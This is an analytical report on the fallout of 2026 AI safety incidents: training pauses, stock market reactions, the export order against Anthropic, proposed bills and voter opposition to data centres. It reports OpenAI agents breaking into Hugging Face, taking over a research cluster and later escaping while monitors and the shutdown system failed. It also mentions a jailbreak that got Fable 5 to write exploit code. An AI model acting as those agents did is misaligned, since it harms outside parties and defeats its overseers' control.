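On the day OpenAI announced the first pause, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters of "an incredible feeling of urgency to advance", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). He also wanted to prepare for similar developments outside the company. If a laboratory expects others to build equally dangerous models soon, it has reason to strengthen its defences but also to keep its pauses short.

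The slowdown reached beyond OpenAI. Anthropic stopped some of its training, and Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. But both companies had incidents of their own. There is no clear case of a developer stopping training solely because of OpenAI's failure, whereas owners of undamaged reactors had to shut them down after Three Mile Island.

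### Did safety work cause the pauses or could it have prevented them?

Someone who sees safety work as a drag on progress could point out that OpenAI paused training because its own staff and outsiders were looking for problems. The best example is the September escape, in which an agent sent queries to a chatbot, with no reported damage. Without monitoring, OpenAI might never have noticed, and training would have continued. The search during the pause then turned up more flaws, which took more time to fix.

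The same reasoning applies poorly to July. Hugging Face discovered the attack without OpenAI's help and announced it four days before OpenAI knew its own agents were to blame. An investigation would probably have led to OpenAI eventually. The agents also disrupted OpenAI's own research by crashing a service that many of its projects relied on and then taking over a cluster. Better detection in May or June would have exposed the problem earlier, when there was less bad news to report.

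Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's report as a series of signs that the company missed or failed to act on. In OpenAI's later tests, models were more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. OpenAI also calculated that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

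OpenAI's staff received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, but let the test continue. Under the rules OpenAI adopted in August, staff have 30 minutes to show that a very serious alert is false, and otherwise they should pause the activity. The September escape reflected badly on the new system, because the model kept running long after the monitors had flagged it. OpenAI needed people with the authority to stop a test and a working shutdown mechanism as much as it needed better monitors.

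If OpenAI had stopped the test on 27 June and spent two weeks securing the shared service, it would have lost two weeks of cybersecurity testing, while most other research could have continued. Instead it lost two weeks of training on its most important models, held back its largest run until the end of August and had to examine much of its other research case by case. On those assumptions, stopping early would have disrupted its research much less.

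But it would not have saved all the time OpenAI lost, since Astra needed stronger security anyway and the September escape used a gap that remained after weeks of repairs. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world. One of the outside investigators also called it a "warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and said it might be the last one we get.

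## What investors did after the warnings of September 2026

The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic lasted weeks, but losing investors' support could slow developers for much longer, because they need outside money for chips and data centres. That risk looked more serious on the weekend of 12 September 2026, when Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace, and Altman and Musk agreed with him. On Monday 14 September, AI-linked shares fell around the world.

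### Chipmakers fell while their biggest customers rose

Many prices partly recovered during the day, so reports written in the morning give larger falls than the closing figures.

| | Largest fall reported during the day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | 13.2% | 10.7% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | about 6% | 5.9% |
| Nvidia | 4.3% | 3.4% |
| Nasdaq Composite | 1.3% | 0.6% |

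SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell furthest. Its shares were down 13.2% at their lowest point, according to the prices in Mint's *SoftBank share price tumbles 14%*, so the figure in the headline is slightly too high. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell to $209 a share, according to Mint's *US market crash*. It closed a little higher, having lost $177 billion in market value, according to 郑 (2026), in *AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元*.

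RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Pare Early Losses But Still Close Mostly Lower* (2026) shows that the Nasdaq regained more than half of its loss by the close. The chip index hardly recovered. Gains by companies that buy chips or sell software explain the difference. Hindustan Times' *AI Leaders Are Calling for a Slowdown* reports that Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta each gained 2% or more. The security company CrowdStrike rose 14%, presumably because investors expected frightened customers to buy more protection. Three hardware suppliers, Corning, Teradyne and Coherent, lost at least 12% each.

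Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, explained the split in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026). If AI progress slows, companies such as Microsoft and Google can stop building data centres and profit from the ones they have. A company that took in $200 billion in cash from its business and spent $180 billion of it on data centres would have $20 billion left. If it cut that spending by a quarter, it would have $65 billion left, while its suppliers would lose $45 billion in sales.

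The gains at Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta are therefore poor evidence that investors expected AI to keep improving at full speed. According to Luria, shareholders would gain from a spending cut that would slow capability progress. Another analyst, Dan Ives, instead attributed the gains to the prospect that Meta and other developers could use any slowdown at OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up. Luria doubted that a slowdown had begun, since no laboratory had announced a moratorium on training.

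### How much of the fall came from the warnings

Investors had other reasons to sell that day. Oil rose above $108 a barrel in the morning, the yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5%, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates two days later, which it did. RTTNews attributes the overall market's movement mainly to oil.

Oil and interest rates do less to explain which shares fell. Higher rates usually hurt software companies too, because much of their value lies in profits expected far in the future, yet an index of American software shares rose by 3.3%. The S&P 500 fell by 0.5%, so even if Nvidia normally moved twice as much as the market, the market's fall would account for only one percentage point of its 3.4% loss.

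Nvidia's shares had also been falling before Amodei's essay. They lost 8.3% over the five trading days that ended on 14 September, according to 郑, which implies that they had lost about 5% by the previous Friday. Safety warnings may have caused some of that earlier fall, since an Anthropic researcher had resigned that week and said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone. But the chip index was still up 84% in a year after Monday's fall, and some investors were probably just taking profits.

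The size of the fall gives a rough idea of how seriously investors took the call to slow down:

fall in price ≈ rise in the probability of a slowdown × loss if it happens

If a real slowdown would cut Nvidia's value by a third, a fall of 3.4% means that investors raised their probability of a slowdown by about ten percentage points. If it would halve Nvidia's value, they raised it by about seven points. Both estimates are probably too high because they attribute the whole fall to the warnings. On these assumptions, investors thought a slowdown somewhat more likely but were far from expecting one.

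SoftBank's fall is harder to interpret because Altman had also said that weekend that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. SoftBank had lost nearly 13% on 26 June after reports that the listing might slip to 2027, according to Capital Market's *Japan markets tumble as tech stocks come under pressure*. That was more than its closing loss on 14 September, and it came two weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Shareholders evidently cared about the listing date whether or not it had anything to do with safety.

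### The Nasdaq recovered within a week

Many analysts immediately played down the warnings. A strategist at HSBC called the resulting fears for technology companies "overblown", and analysts at Bank of America still expected strong demand for AI computing for several years (Bloomberg, *Global markets fall sharply as AI slowdown worries hit chipmakers*, 2026).

On 21 September the Nasdaq closed at a record 27,122, according to STL.News' *Stock Market Today* (2026). The chip index rose 4.3% that day. The Nasdaq was then 3% above its level on the Friday before Amodei's essay. Oil prices and bond yields had fallen, so the recovery, like the original drop, had causes besides AI.

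The Nasdaq fell by 0.9% on 28 September, during OpenAI's second training pause. La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 9/28/2026* (2026) attributes the fall to bond yields, which had reached their highest level since 2007. Nvidia's shares rose that day because the company had announced up to $150 billion in additional share buybacks.

Nvidia closed at a record $238.90 on 5 October, according to finanzen.at's *Nvidia Is About 4% From Becoming the First $6 Trillion Company* (2026). That was about 13% above its close on 14 September. dpa-AFX's *Nvidia mit Rekordhoch* (2026) credits both the buyback and hopes that AI agents such as Meta's Muse would increase demand for chips. Escaped agents had helped to prompt the warnings three weeks earlier, but investors now saw agents as a reason to buy Nvidia.

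AI shares fell much further on 22 October, when Nvidia lost 4.4% and the Nasdaq lost 2.6%, more than four times its loss on 14 September. Los Angeles Times' *Sharp drops for AI stocks overwhelm markets worldwide as oil prices jump* (2026) attributes the falls to the rising cost of borrowing for data centres and to worries that share prices had climbed too high. It does not mention safety.

### The July break-in had no clear effect on prices

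AI shares also fell on 16 July, the day Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems. The Nasdaq lost 1.5% and Nvidia 2.4%, according to AsiaOne's *Slumping AI stocks drag down markets around the world* (2026). The Nasdaq fell more that day than it did after the call for a slowdown.

But the break-in probably had little to do with the fall in share prices. The AsiaOne report attributes the fall to high share prices and doubts that demand for chips would last, and does not mention Hugging Face. Some of the largest losses were at companies whose shares had risen sharply, such as the memory maker Sandisk, which fell 12.6% but was still up 494% for the year. South Korea's main index lost 6.4% that day, probably before Hugging Face had published anything, and had fallen more than 5% three other times in the previous couple of weeks.

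On 16 July nobody outside OpenAI could know that its agents were responsible for the attack. The company admitted it on 21 July, and Nvidia's shares reached a low of about $190 later that month. Mint's *Nvidia on fire again after massive $1 trn wipe out recently* describes that low as the end of a two-month sell-off, which it attributes to questions about the huge sums companies were spending on AI. Because the decline began well before the attack, it is weak evidence that the attack frightened investors.

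The September fall is easier to connect to AI safety, but the chipmakers' shareholders feared lower spending. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares whose prices might have reflected investors' fear of lawsuits or lost customers. The break-ins seem to have affected share prices mainly because they led the heads of AI companies to ask for a slower pace.

### Listings and loans

Altman said OpenAI was postponing its listing for safety reasons. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reports that he confirmed a delay until 2027. Reports of the same delay had appeared in June, so the break-in cannot have been its only cause. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, dismissed the executives' warnings as "hype and puffery" and a cover for slowing growth. He offered no evidence in the message,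 but a company about to disappoint investors would have reason to cite safety instead.

OpenAI could still raise money privately. The day after the share fall, *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that SoftBank had secured a loan of $11.87 billion to invest in the company, more than the $10 billion it had sought. The lenders may have committed before the weekend. According to Reuters, Bloomberg later reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, compared with $852 billion in March. Even if investors agreed to only part of that increase, OpenAI would be worth far more than before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

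Anthropic went ahead with its plans to go public. In mid-September, The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* reported that the listing was expected in October and, citing unnamed sources, that Nvidia might become a major investor. Roytburg notes that Z.AI, a leading Chinese developer, raised $5 billion on the same weekend that Amodei called for restraint. A fall in American share prices would have done little to slow a rival that had just raised money.

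### Revenue and spending on data centres

The latest revenue figures also come largely from unnamed sources. Axios put OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, at nearly $70 billion in late September, but reports in mid-August had put it at just over $40 billion. The two figures may not measure the same thing, because the increase is very large for six weeks. One source told Reuters that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. These figures are too uncertain to show whether either company lost some customers because of the incidents, but they don't suggest that sales collapsed.

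Spending plans were also rising. After first-quarter results, the Financial Times counted about $725 billion of planned capital spending for 2026 by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, up 77% on 2025. Alphabet and Amazon raised their plans again in July. Morgan Stanley's Brian Nowak forecasts that AI spending will exceed $1.2 trillion in 2027, according to the Straits Times. The companies made their 2026 plans before Amodei's essay and had already committed much of the money, so the plans are weak evidence of how they would respond to a real slowdown.

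A slowdown would most endanger companies that have borrowed heavily. Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at the bank Swissquote, pointed out that leases, debts and electricity contracts would remain even if demand for computing grew more slowly. CoreWeave, for example, borrows to buy Nvidia's chips and rents them out. If a company like that could not repay its lenders, they might refuse to finance other data centres, and a brief pause in training could become a lasting cut in computing power.

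By the autumn, shareholders were becoming less willing to fund expansion, mainly because of its cost. Meta's shares fell 7% on 22 October after its profit missed forecasts and it announced a new class of shares to help pay for AI. CBS News reports that the research firm Capital Economics expects an AI bubble to burst in 2027 and the S&P 500 to lose more than 20% by the end of that year. If such a crash followed another safety failure, people would probably blame the failure, even though some forecasters had expected a crash anyway.

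### Nvidia's chief executive resigns

Nvidia's scandal in November 2026 was unrelated to unsafe AI. On 29 October the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a former executive at one of Nvidia's customers was passing information to China and had become close to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. The spying allegation is unproven. IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 10% After Jensen Huang Resigns* reported that Huang admitted on 8 November that he had been unfaithful to his wife, and resigned on 12 November.

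Nvidia's shares fell as much as 14% that morning, a loss of $601 billion. The Straits Times' *Nvidia market value sinks below US$4 trillion after CEO Jensen Huang resigns* reported that this would be the largest one-day loss for any company if it lasted until the close. But the shares closed down only 4.3%, according to The Free Press Journal's *Jensen Huang Slips To 13th Position On Forbes Rich List*. That works out to a loss of roughly $180 billion, about the same as on 14 September.

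Shares in Nvidia's competitors fell after the call to slow down and rose after the scandal. On 14 September AMD lost 4.4% and Broadcom 4.8%, because investors expected lower spending on AI to hurt every chipmaker. On 12 November both gained more than 4%, because customers who lost confidence in Nvidia could buy from them instead. Companies that depended on Nvidia fell with it that day, including CoreWeave, which lost 8.1%.

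The scandal explains only part of Nvidia's decline that autumn. At the close on 12 November, the shares were about 30% below their October record, a loss of roughly $1.9 trillion. Only about a quarter of that, nearly $500 billion, was lost after the end of the previous week, which was just before Huang's admission. The New York Times report of 29 October may have caused some of the earlier fall. During trading on 12 November, Nvidia was down 15% for the year, while the chip index was up 47%.

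Pressure from President Trump led the board to reinstate Huang as chief executive 11 days after he resigned (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By then the scandal had strengthened calls in Congress for tighter controls on AI chip exports to China.

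## How Washington and the states responded in 2026

Congress wanted tighter export controls on chips after the Nvidia scandal, but the Commerce Department had already used export law against an American AI developer. In June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the department ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models from foreigners, and Anthropic withdrew them altogether. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known case of the US applying export controls to a particular frontier model.

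### Anthropic's models go offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 was available only to a few trusted organisations for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

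Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that federal officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government had given it 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Late that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone that evening.

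The models stayed offline for 18 days, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), although some American organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

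Lutnick did not explain the danger in his letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that administers export controls, told a House committee in July that the government had based the decision on its evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic said nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to harm. The government therefore seems to have acted because of what the model could do and evidence that users could access that capability, without waiting for an incident.

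Anthropic disputed even that danger. Every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it also says government researchers judged both its old and new safeguards extremely strong.

The block complicates the argument that safety work prevents delays. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) adds that testers spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards. More safety work helped to end the block, but no developer can promise that nobody will ever find a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new frontier model releases.

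The order probably had little effect on capability progress, because it restricted who could use the models and Anthropic could continue training others. Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access, which might have slowed some research, but they could still use older models.

### A disputed use of export law

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company privately that it needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis novel and uncertain. The rule Lutnick relied on concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but he restricted foreigners from every country. He also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology.

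It is also unclear whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. Inside the United States, sharing technology with a foreigner counts as an export only if it "releases" the technology. Fable's users see its answers but never its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The government could reply that foreign developers can copy a model by distillation, asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. But the rules do not count sharing finished software with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can work backwards from it to something like its source code.

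The order had a firmer legal basis where it covered foreign employees who work directly with the weights, since giving someone the weights probably releases the technology. Restricting these employees could also slow research the most. A future letter could take skilled foreign staff off a project even if courts decided that customers' access was not an export.

The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Lutnick withdrew it. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already asked him whether he had skipped legally required consultation and public notice, and whether unrestricted models had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026)). Kessler later told Congress that the order had not needed review by other departments.

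### The government limits OpenAI's launch

In late June two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI began on 26 June with about 20 partners, and that the government had to approve each one. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* describes this more mildly, saying that the company told the government which partners were taking part.

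This was a request, made under a voluntary executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June. The order invited developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before trusted partners received them. But Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate, and OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

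OpenAI called the limited launch a short-term step and expected to make the models generally available within weeks. Altman accepted the need for extensive safety tests but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. Officials were worried about what the model could do, as they had been with Fable 5.

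### A softer response to the break-ins

The Trump administration imposed no comparable restriction after the summer's break-ins. When Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slower pace in September, Trump dismissed warnings of catastrophe as "a hoax". Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said industries could regulate themselves. Vice President JD Vance argued that the companies already had the power to prevent bad outcomes, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. House Democrats demanded that the House cancel a recess and pass AI rules.

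On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A bad report from the auditor might still embarrass a company into pausing.

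The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has more power. It can demand documents and testimony, and sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. In some earlier settlements over misused personal data, it made companies delete the algorithms they had built from that data. A similar order could force a frontier developer to delete a finished model, but the FTC would need to prove a violation or persuade the company to settle.

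An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. If so, the disclosure did not prompt the inquiry, though the FTC may have broadened it afterwards.

Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. Democratic committee leaders in the House have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, National Law Review reports. The companies can refuse for now, but from January 2027 Democrats will control the committees and be able to issue subpoenas, which can force companies to hand over records and executives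 to testify. Although a subpoena cannot stop a training run, the records might help people suing the company.

### Bills that could stop training

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) summarises the main federal bills. Of these, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would slow AI most. It would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until the government had set up an agency to protect the public. The pause would have no fixed end, so a dispute over the agency could prolong it for years.

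The bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission and keep running when people try to shut it down. OpenAI's agents have already entered secured systems without permission, so the bill's reach depends heavily on whether a system would have to meet every criterion or only some of them.

Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor of the bill, plans another, the Human Control Over AI Act. It would ban models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors, until Congress set safeguards. Employees who deployed an unauthorised system or disabled its safeguards could face criminal penalties. The threat of prosecution might make engineers more cautious than a fine on their employer would.

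The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in June, mainly requires incident reports, independent audits and safety assessments. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a developer's work on a frontier model, including its internal use, if that work posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could use this power to halt training, one developer at a time. The standard looks much harder to meet than the one Lutnick applied in June, when a narrow jailbreak was enough.

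Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain a technical way to shut down their AI systems. The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown when a system caused certain catastrophic incidents. Such orders would mainly stop systems already doing harm, so they would seldom delay training. A bill from the Republican senator John Kennedy would leave control of the switch to the companies. When one of OpenAI's agents escaped in September, the company's automatic shutdown system failed, so legally requiring a switch would help only if someone tested it.

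Other proposals would make failures more expensive. Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy want to make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make developers liable when an AI system causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful for a person. Either bill would give developers a financial reason to do more safety work without giving any official the power to halt training.

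### The votes needed in a divided government

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Kennedy said in September that passing an AI bill would be impossible before the midterms and probably also in the weeks after them, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

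Democrats will then hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even a united Democratic party would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

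The party is not united. National Law Review describes proposals ranging from federal technical standards to charters like those banks need. The FRONTIER Act has bipartisan sponsors, but Lau and colleagues report that Trahan, its Democratic co-author, is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would add audits of recursive self-improvement and leave stricter state laws in force. Sanders still called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence in a Senate speech on 2 December, according to Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech*.

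National Law Review expects that comprehensive AI legislation may stay out of reach as attention turns to the 2028 presidential election, unless there is a major AI incident. That is a forecast by lawyers, but it fits the argument that a serious failure could bring restrictions that are politically impossible today. Limits on chip exports are more likely to pass, because both parties support attaching them to the annual defence bill. These limits would mainly restrict China and might make chips easier for American developers to buy.

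### Would slowing down help China?

Opponents of a slowdown say it would let China win the AI race. Johnson has called losing that race a threat to every American. The strongest version of their argument is also about safety. American law cannot bind Chinese developers, so if the United States stopped for a year and China continued, companies that American regulators cannot inspect would still build equally dangerous systems, perhaps some months later. Some of those companies publish their models' weights, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. The United States would then have to defend itself with weaker AI than its attackers had.

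Critics of the June block said it gave Chinese developers of open models valuable time, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Blocking a product for eighteen days probably helped those developers only a little, but a halt to training with no end date would help them far more.

Chinese developers partly depend on American progress. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of distilling its models, and they would have less to copy if new American models came more slowly. The United States can also restrict chip sales to China. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, according to licensing records released in November. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending its H200 chips to China. Still,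 by approving such sales, the United States is not doing everything it can to protect its lead.

The length of a slowdown matters too. If American developers were six months ahead, a two-month delay would leave them four months ahead even if China did not slow down. The pause that Sanders and Casar propose could use up the whole lead.

A lead over China is also little protection against losing control of one's own systems. OpenAI was ahead of China when its agents took over one of its research clusters. Whether people have good reason to support or oppose a long pause depends on which they fear more, Chinese use of AI or a loss of control. The Guardian columnist Shakeel Hashim, quoted in The Week, describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would benefit from a general slowdown but each participant has an incentive to keep going. He wants the government to set a minimum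 standard. That could work among American companies, but it would not bind China.

The Trump administration did not always prioritize winning the AI race. In June it forced one of the most capable American models off the market because officials saw a specific security threat.

### What was law by December

California and New York have gone further than Congress. California's law on frontier models, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, an amount OpenAI takes in in under ten minutes if its revenue is close to $70 billion a year.

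New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version would also have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments removed that ban. Both laws could delay a release while a developer finishes its paperwork, but neither requires state approval to train or release a model.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it could stop |
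|---|---|---|
| Export order to Anthropic | Withdrawn on 30 June | Foreigners' access to two models |
| June executive order | In force, voluntary | Nothing by itself |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Nothing by itself |
| California's frontier law | In force | No training; fines for breaking its rules |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, main duties start in January 2027 | No training; fines for breaking its rules |
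| FRONTIER Act | Proposed, under revision | One developer's training, in an emergency |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposed | All advanced AI development until a new agency exists |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | AI systems that cause certain catastrophic incidents |

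## Public opinion and the opposition to data centres

Most Americans thought AI was developing too quickly, but Congress had passed no law to slow it by early December 2026. The research centre AP-NORC polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, two weeks after Amodei called for a slower pace. Of those polled, 64% said AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, 25% said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said it was developing too quickly.

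### Opinion before and after the break-ins

About as many people said AI was advancing too quickly before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63% for February, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in May. The questions differed slightly, and Pew also let people say they were not sure, which 16% did. Among people who gave an opinion, 75% chose "too quickly" in Pew's February poll and 66% in AP-NORC's September poll. The break-ins did not cause an obvious jump in worry, though it would be rash to conclude that they reduced it.

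Since 2021, Pew has also asked how the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that the share who felt more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in summer 2023, as ChatGPT became popular. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, and was 52% in late June 2026. People have become more worried about work, with the share who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rising from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026.

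An Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post surveyed 2,545 adults on 9–13 October. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 57% called AI bad for society and 42% good. Nearly three quarters saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65% for eliminating many jobs and 33% for causing human extinction. The summer's break-ins may have raised the figure for hacking, but there is no earlier result for the same question to compare it with.

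Two thirds of those polled in October also said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and that view was not new either. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that in a survey that ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, 68% thought the government had done too little. The figure had been about the same in the spring.

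A survey experiment could measure the effect of an accident more directly. Researchers would describe the accident to a random half of respondents and compare their support for restrictions with the other half's. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on the 2026 break-ins.

### AI and data centres in the midterm elections

An opinion can gain political weight without becoming more common if more people base their votes on it. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in an NBC News exit poll called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. Crowell & Moring describes this combined 56% as referring to "AI and data centers". If the question combined the two, the answers don't distinguish fear of AI from annoyance about electricity bills. Voters could also call several issues major, and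 they were more concerned about the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy.

Democrats who had campaigned against data centres won important races, including Gina Hinojosa's for governor of Texas and Sherrod Brown's for the Senate in Ohio. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after controlling for party and ideology. But some opponents may have adopted their view of data centres from a candidate they already preferred. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republican voters also opposed having a data centre nearby but still voted mainly for Republicans.

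### Forty results out of 41

Developers need data centres to train frontier models, and local governments have a say in where data centres are built. Voters who oppose them can therefore restrict their construction without waiting for Congress to act.

On 3 November, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to the complete count in National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, which rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects.

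News reports gave several other totals. The figure of 33 wins out of 45 dates from early the next morning, when opponents of data centres were leading in six more places and five others had published no results, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites a count of at least 50 for the whole year, including votes held in the spring. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) gives a total of 47 measures, which is harder to reconcile with the others. Trackers may disagree about what counts as one measure. Ohio's 18 communities, for example, had 21 measures if each of Wilmington's four rezoning questions counts separately.

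Most of these votes did not ban data centres outright. Oxford County in Maine approved a 180-day moratorium, while voters in Morgan, Illinois, only advised county officials to impose restrictions, according to Talking Points Memo's *Americans Brought Their Righteous Anger Toward Big Tech Oligarchs and Data Centers*. Wilmington's vote had a more direct effect because it rejected the rezoning needed for a proposed $6 billion data centre.

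Many measures, especially in the Midwest, apply only to data centres that draw more than about 25 megawatts. They allow ordinary data centres but block the huge campuses that AI developers want. A one-gigawatt campus would draw about 40 times the limit. The campaign group Conserve Ohio hopes to put a similar limit into the state's constitution in 2027. Ohio has more than 200 projects planned or under construction, so a statewide limit would affect AI developers far more than a series of town votes.

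Existing projects are mostly safe, because state laws often protect approvals developers already hold. According to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), Ohio projects that have permits or are under construction are likely to go ahead largely as planned.

### Texas pauses, then partly resumes

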